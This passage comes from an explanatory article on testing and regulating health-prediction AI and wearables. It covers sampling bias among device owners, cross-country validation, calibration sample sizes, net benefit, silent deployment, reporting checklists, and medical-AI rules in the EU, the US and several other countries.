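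The claim also determines whom to recruit. A sleep app that only watch buyers will use should be tested on watch buyers, but testing on them is no longer enough if a health ministry plans to give the same watch to every patient with diabetes.

### Recruiting people who don't own the device

Wearable studies often rely on volunteers who already have a device, and there may be few of them. *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* reports that only 52,860 of the 633,547 participants (8.3%) in All of Us, a large American health research programme, had a Fitbit on record. Owners lived in areas with an average household income of $65,999, compared with $64,848 for everyone else. The difference is small, but each area covers all addresses that share the first three digits of a postcode, so the averages can hide large differences between neighbours.

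Comparing individuals reveals more. According to *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset*, participants could share data from their own device or receive a free Fitbit from the programme. *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* reports that those who received a free Fitbit were more likely to have an income below $35,000, were less likely to be white, and walked less than those who used their own device. Fewer of them had a full year of data. This may be partly because the programme began enrolling people for free devices only in February 2021 and the data end in October 2023, so some joined too late to complete a year.

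*American Life in Realtime (2023)*, published in *Nature Medicine*, introduced a registry of the same name that does not rely on people who already own wearable devices. Its researchers invited members of a panel that represents US adults and gave Fitbits to the roughly one thousand who took part. Chaturvedi and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) used the registry to train a model that detects COVID-19 infections and compared it with a model trained on All of Us volunteers who owned their devices.

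The model trained on volunteers' data scored higher at first, with an AUROC of 0.93 on data like its own. On outside data it fell to 0.68, losing more than half of its advantage over chance. The American Life in Realtime model held at 0.84 on outside data, although the volunteer programme had far more participants to draw on. A company that tested each model only on data like its own would have chosen the one that did worse on outside data.

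The experiment used only two data sources, so it can't show how much of the fall in performance came from who owned a device. The projects may also have differed in how they identified infections or in how regularly people wore the Fitbit. AUROC also doesn't measure calibration. But both groups lived in the United States, so the result shows how much a model's performance can fall even within one country. It also means the better model's results can't be assumed to hold in Dhaka, because a sample chosen to represent Americans doesn't represent people there.

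### Keeping a whole country out of training

To test whether a model works in a new country, researchers have to keep every record from that country out of training, as the phone-sensing researchers did for their country-agnostic models. Splitting the records at random only tests whether the model works for more people from the same places.

The excluded country's data must also stay out of earlier steps, such as choosing features or calculating the average used to standardise a signal. To test SensorFM strictly in a new country, for example, its developers would have to recalculate each signal's mean and standard deviation without that country's data.

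The model is worth testing twice, first exactly as the company would sell it and then after recalibration on a separate local sample. The first test shows how it would perform if a clinic used it unchanged, and the second shows how much a modest local study would improve it. When researchers report only the second result, as GluFormer's did after refitting the final formula in every cohort, a clinic can't tell how well the model would work without recalibration.

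The number of countries limits what such a test can establish, however many people it includes in each. Suppose a model's ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) is 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7 in five large national studies. The average is very close to 1, so the model might seem well calibrated. But if a sixth country differs from these five about as much as they differ from one another, its O/E could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.5. Adding another 100,000 people in the same five countries would hardly narrow that range, but adding ten more countries would.

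### How many cases does a calibration check need?

The precision of O/E depends more on how many people fall ill than on how many take part. The table shows the range of O/E values that chance alone could produce if a model were perfectly calibrated and the disease fairly rare.

| People who fall ill | Range of O/E expected by chance | What the check can show |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 to 1.86 | Only very large errors |
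| 25 | 0.68 to 1.48 | Whether risks are roughly double or half what they should be |
| 100 | 0.82 to 1.22 | The average error, fairly well |
| 200 | 0.87 to 1.15 | The average error, and usually whether high and low risks are both right |

A useful target is therefore at least 100 cases, and preferably 200 or more, in each group the researchers want to judge separately. Each added group makes the study more expensive. If six groups each have a ten-year risk of 4%, getting 200 cases in every group would mean following 30,000 people for a decade.

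Smaller studies are still worth doing because they can reveal large errors. If a score predicted 40 heart attacks and only ten occurred, the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) would be 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.46. Ten cases would be enough to rule the score out. An error of that size is realistic, since the coronary Framingham score overpredicted by about as much in some Asian studies. But ten cases can't show that a score is good. With so few, a model whose predictions are 50% too high will often pass a statistical test, so a finding of "no significant miscalibration" is very weak evidence that the model is well calibrated.

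Researchers with few cases can also choose an outcome that occurs sooner. The PREVENT equations predict risk over 10 or 30 years, but researchers could test them over a shorter period by using the scaling factors from the multinational validation. They would then need more people to get the same number of cases. If a group is still too small, it is more honest to report a wide interval for that group than an average for everybody.

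### Counting the consequences with net benefit

Calibration doesn't directly show whether using a model would do any good. Net benefit does, by combining the cases it finds with the false alarms it causes:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of people tested, and t is the risk threshold at which someone acts. True positives are people above the threshold who have or develop the disease, and false positives are people above it who don't. As explained earlier, t / (1 − t) is the harm of one unnecessary action divided by the benefit of a necessary one.

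A hypothetical app screens 1,000 people for undiagnosed diabetes, which 60 of them have. Local doctors would accept nine needless blood tests for each case found, so t is 10% and each false positive counts as one-ninth of a true positive. The table compares the original app, a locally recalibrated version, and the two options that need no app.

| Who gets a blood test | People with diabetes | People without | Net benefit per 1,000 |
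|---|---|---|---|
| Those the original app flags | 45 | 255 | 16.7 |
| Those the recalibrated app flags | 39 | 141 | 23.3 |
| Everybody | 60 | 940 | −44.4 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 23.3 is equivalent to finding 23.3 people with diabetes without any needless tests. The recalibrated app finds six fewer cases than the original but still has a higher net benefit, because it avoids 114 needless tests. Of the 120 people whom only the original app flags, 5% have diabetes, which is half the level at which the doctors meant to act.

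The number of needless tests people will accept differs between settings, so researchers should ask patients and doctors in each setting for their threshold before evaluating the app, then report net benefit across the range of answers. They should also calculate net benefit for each large group, since the app can do more harm than good in one group even when the overall net benefit is positive.

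Net benefit assumes that finding a case helps, and by the same amount each time. If people in a district can't afford diabetes medication, an app with a high calculated net benefit may not improve anyone's health, and only a trial comparing people with and without the app would show this.

### Run it silently, then keep watching

Before anyone acts on a model's output, a clinic can run the model silently, feeding it live data while hiding the results from staff and patients. This often exposes faults that a tidy research dataset would not contain. For example, a clinic in Guangzhou that records glucose in mmol/L might send a normal reading of 5.5 to software that reads it as 5.5 mg/dL, which would be a medical emergency. The silent run also shows how many alarms a nurse would face on an ordinary day, and whether the number jumps during a festival or a fast.

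A few months may be enough to compare an infection alarm's hidden predictions with what happened. Checking a ten-year heart-risk score this way would take ten years. The clinic can instead apply the score to records from ten years ago, if it has them, and use the silent period to check the inputs and the share of patients who score above the threshold.

Another advantage of silent results is that the model has not yet influenced the outcomes it predicts. Once doctors treat the people a score flags, fewer of them fall ill, so even a correct score can seem to overestimate risk. Rising statin use during a study can have the same effect. If a developer lowered the predictions to match these outcomes, some future patients would miss out on the same medication. After launch, the clinic therefore needs to record who received treatment as well as who fell ill.

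Monitoring should also cover signs that appear sooner than disease, such as changes in the mix of users, the number of alarms in each group and the share of people who switch alarms off. Small numbers make it easy to overreact. If a clinic expects 25 cases in a group each quarter, chance alone could produce from about 15 to 35, so one bad quarter justifies a closer look but doesn't justify changing the model.

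### What the research checklists ask

Researchers have written standards for much of this process. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist of what a published study of a prediction model should report. The items include the intended population and users, where the data came from and how representative they are, known health inequalities between groups, and performance in important subgroups with confidence intervals. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can follow every item and still use a badly chosen sample.

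*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging the study itself, 16 on how researchers built a model and 18 on how they tested it. One is whether the rules for including people produced a representative dataset. Others cover sample size, leaks between training and test data, and whether the evaluation included measures such as calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Assessors separately rate whether the participants match the people for whom they intend to use the model. A Kenyan ministry could therefore conclude that an American study was well conducted but of little relevance to Kenya.

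The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in 2024, cover how to document and use datasets. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for dataset creators, who should document such things as who is in the data, who is missing and how they assigned people to groups. The other 11 are for data users, who should identify the groups most at risk of harm in their setting and test the model on each.

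Compliance has been poor, at least with the older standards. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro et al., 2022) checked 152 articles against the original TRIPOD checklist. The median article met 39% of the items. Almost all the articles adequately described the source of their data, but only about 6% adequately described the model's performance.

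Moons and colleagues report that reviews of AI prediction models have consistently found poor methods and poor reporting. The main faults include small samples and badly handled missing data. It is too early to tell whether the new standards have helped, because a scoring system for the updated checklist, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline (2025)*, appeared online only in December 2025. None of these standards is a law, but a journal or regulator can require them.

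### The European Union: a duty that has not started

Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal rule about local baselines. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, datasets for high-risk AI must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Article 10(3) adds that the data must be sufficiently representative of those people. Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

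On a plain reading, "behavioural" could cover fasting, shift work or shared meals. But the duty extends only as far as the system's intended purpose requires, and the company defines that purpose. The duty also concerns use in the EU, so it would protect a Bangladeshi family in Rome but not their relatives in Dhaka.

A company can meet the data requirements with a combination of datasets, which seems to allow pretraining a model on worldwide data and then adapting and testing it locally. A system trained and tested on data from the intended setting should be presumed to comply with the relevant requirement, according to the passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*.

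None of this binds medical AI yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore train a heart-risk app only on American data, launch it for private clinics in July 2028, and keep selling the same version without meeting Article 10.

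The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Companies still have no agreed test of what "sufficiently representative" means. The Commission also has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

The rule could change again before it takes effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of EU device law that, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), would make that law the main framework for medical AI. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, argues for a single route of this kind in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Germany's association of testing companies warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The European Parliament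 is due to vote on the reform this month, but that vote alone won't make it law (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026).

Device law already requires clinical evidence for a product's intended patients, so medical AI would still be regulated after a change. But the change could remove the explicit reference to geography and behaviour, unless legislators copy it into the device rules.

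### The United States: the purpose decides

In the US, a health product's legal status depends largely on what its maker claims it is for. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease is not a medical device. *General Wellness*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2026, explains how the agency treats such products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes the update as a partial response to uncertainty about wearables and AI.

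Wellness products may display "baselines", trends and ranges, and relate them to sleep, stress or recovery. They may also suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading is out of range. A product loses its wellness status if it names a disease, calls the reading abnormal or recommends treatment. A watch can therefore show a woman that her overnight reading was outside the usual range, using a norm from the wrong country that the FDA has not reviewed.

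The FDA limits this policy to low-risk products, but its three questions about risk are whether a product is invasive, is implanted, or uses something potentially dangerous such as a laser. Bad advice from a mis-specified baseline doesn't fit easily into any of them. If a non-invasive sensor displays values that resemble clinical ones, such as blood pressure, the maker must have validated those values to stay within the policy. Validation would help with sensor errors, but an accurate reading can still be compared with the wrong baseline. The FDA also warns that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

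Blood-pressure monitors, electrocardiogram software and continuous glucose monitors remain medical devices. Heart-risk calculators are harder to classify because US law exempts some software that supports a doctor's decision if the doctor can independently review the reasons for its recommendation.

### WHO guidance and the rules in India, China and Brazil

The World Health Organization warned in its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health that systems trained mainly on people in high-income countries may perform poorly elsewhere. It recommends in *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) that systems be tested on independent data that represent the intended population and setting. Governments are not required to follow this advice.

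Under India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017, a new type of device normally needs clinical evidence from India. The regulator can waive this requirement if the device is approved in the UK, the US, Australia, Canada or Japan, it has been on sale there for at least two years, and there is no reason to expect it to perform differently in the Indian population. The applicant must also commit to studying the device after launch.

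This works well when earlier research has found a difference, but when nobody has looked for one, the lack of evidence favours the company. Choudhry and colleagues pointed out that no one had studied individual glucose responses to food in people living in India. A regulator would therefore have had no Indian findings to check an imported model against.

China's guidance is more specific about daily life. Its 2018 guideline on foreign clinical trials of medical devices lists eating habits, religious beliefs, lifestyle, obesity and economic status among the differences that could affect results. Applicants who rely on foreign data must consider whether these differences matter for their device, so an imported diabetes tool would have to address Chinese diets. However, under China's 2021 rules for classifying medical AI software, a product counts as a device only if it analyses data from medical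 devices for a medical purpose. A risk calculator that relies on answers a user types in may not qualify.

Brazil's 2022 rules for medical software exclude wellness software altogether, much as the EU does for products meant for lifestyle and well-being.

### Consumer products outside these duties

Much of the software that gives daily health advice can avoid medical review if its maker describes it carefully. The table shows how the rules would usually apply.

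| Product | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep score, step target or calorie log | Not a medical device if sold for lifestyle and well-being | Wellness product |
| Watch notice that last night's readings were unusual | Depends on the stated purpose | Wellness product if it names no disease and doesn't call the reading abnormal |
| App that infers mood from pulse | May be high-risk as emotion recognition from December 2027 | Wellness product if it claims only to help manage stress |
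| AI that predicts heart disease to guide treatment | Medical device, generally under Article 10 from August 2028 | Medical device unless the exemption for doctors' software applies |

A product's regulatory status can also change with its use. A sleep score is a wellness feature when people view it on their own wearable. If an insurer used AI to set health-insurance premiums from the same score, the EU would treat that AI system as high-risk from December 2027, and the insurer's supplier would need data suited to the people whose premiums the system set.

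Wellness products still have to obey general consumer law, so a company can't invent claims about accuracy. But a duty not to mislead customers is much weaker than a duty to test a product on them. One of the FDA's examples of an acceptable wellness claim is that software that tracks calories and helps with a healthy eating plan may help people live well with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The maker of a calorie app could make that claim to a Chinese American man with diabetes without testing the app on the food he eats.
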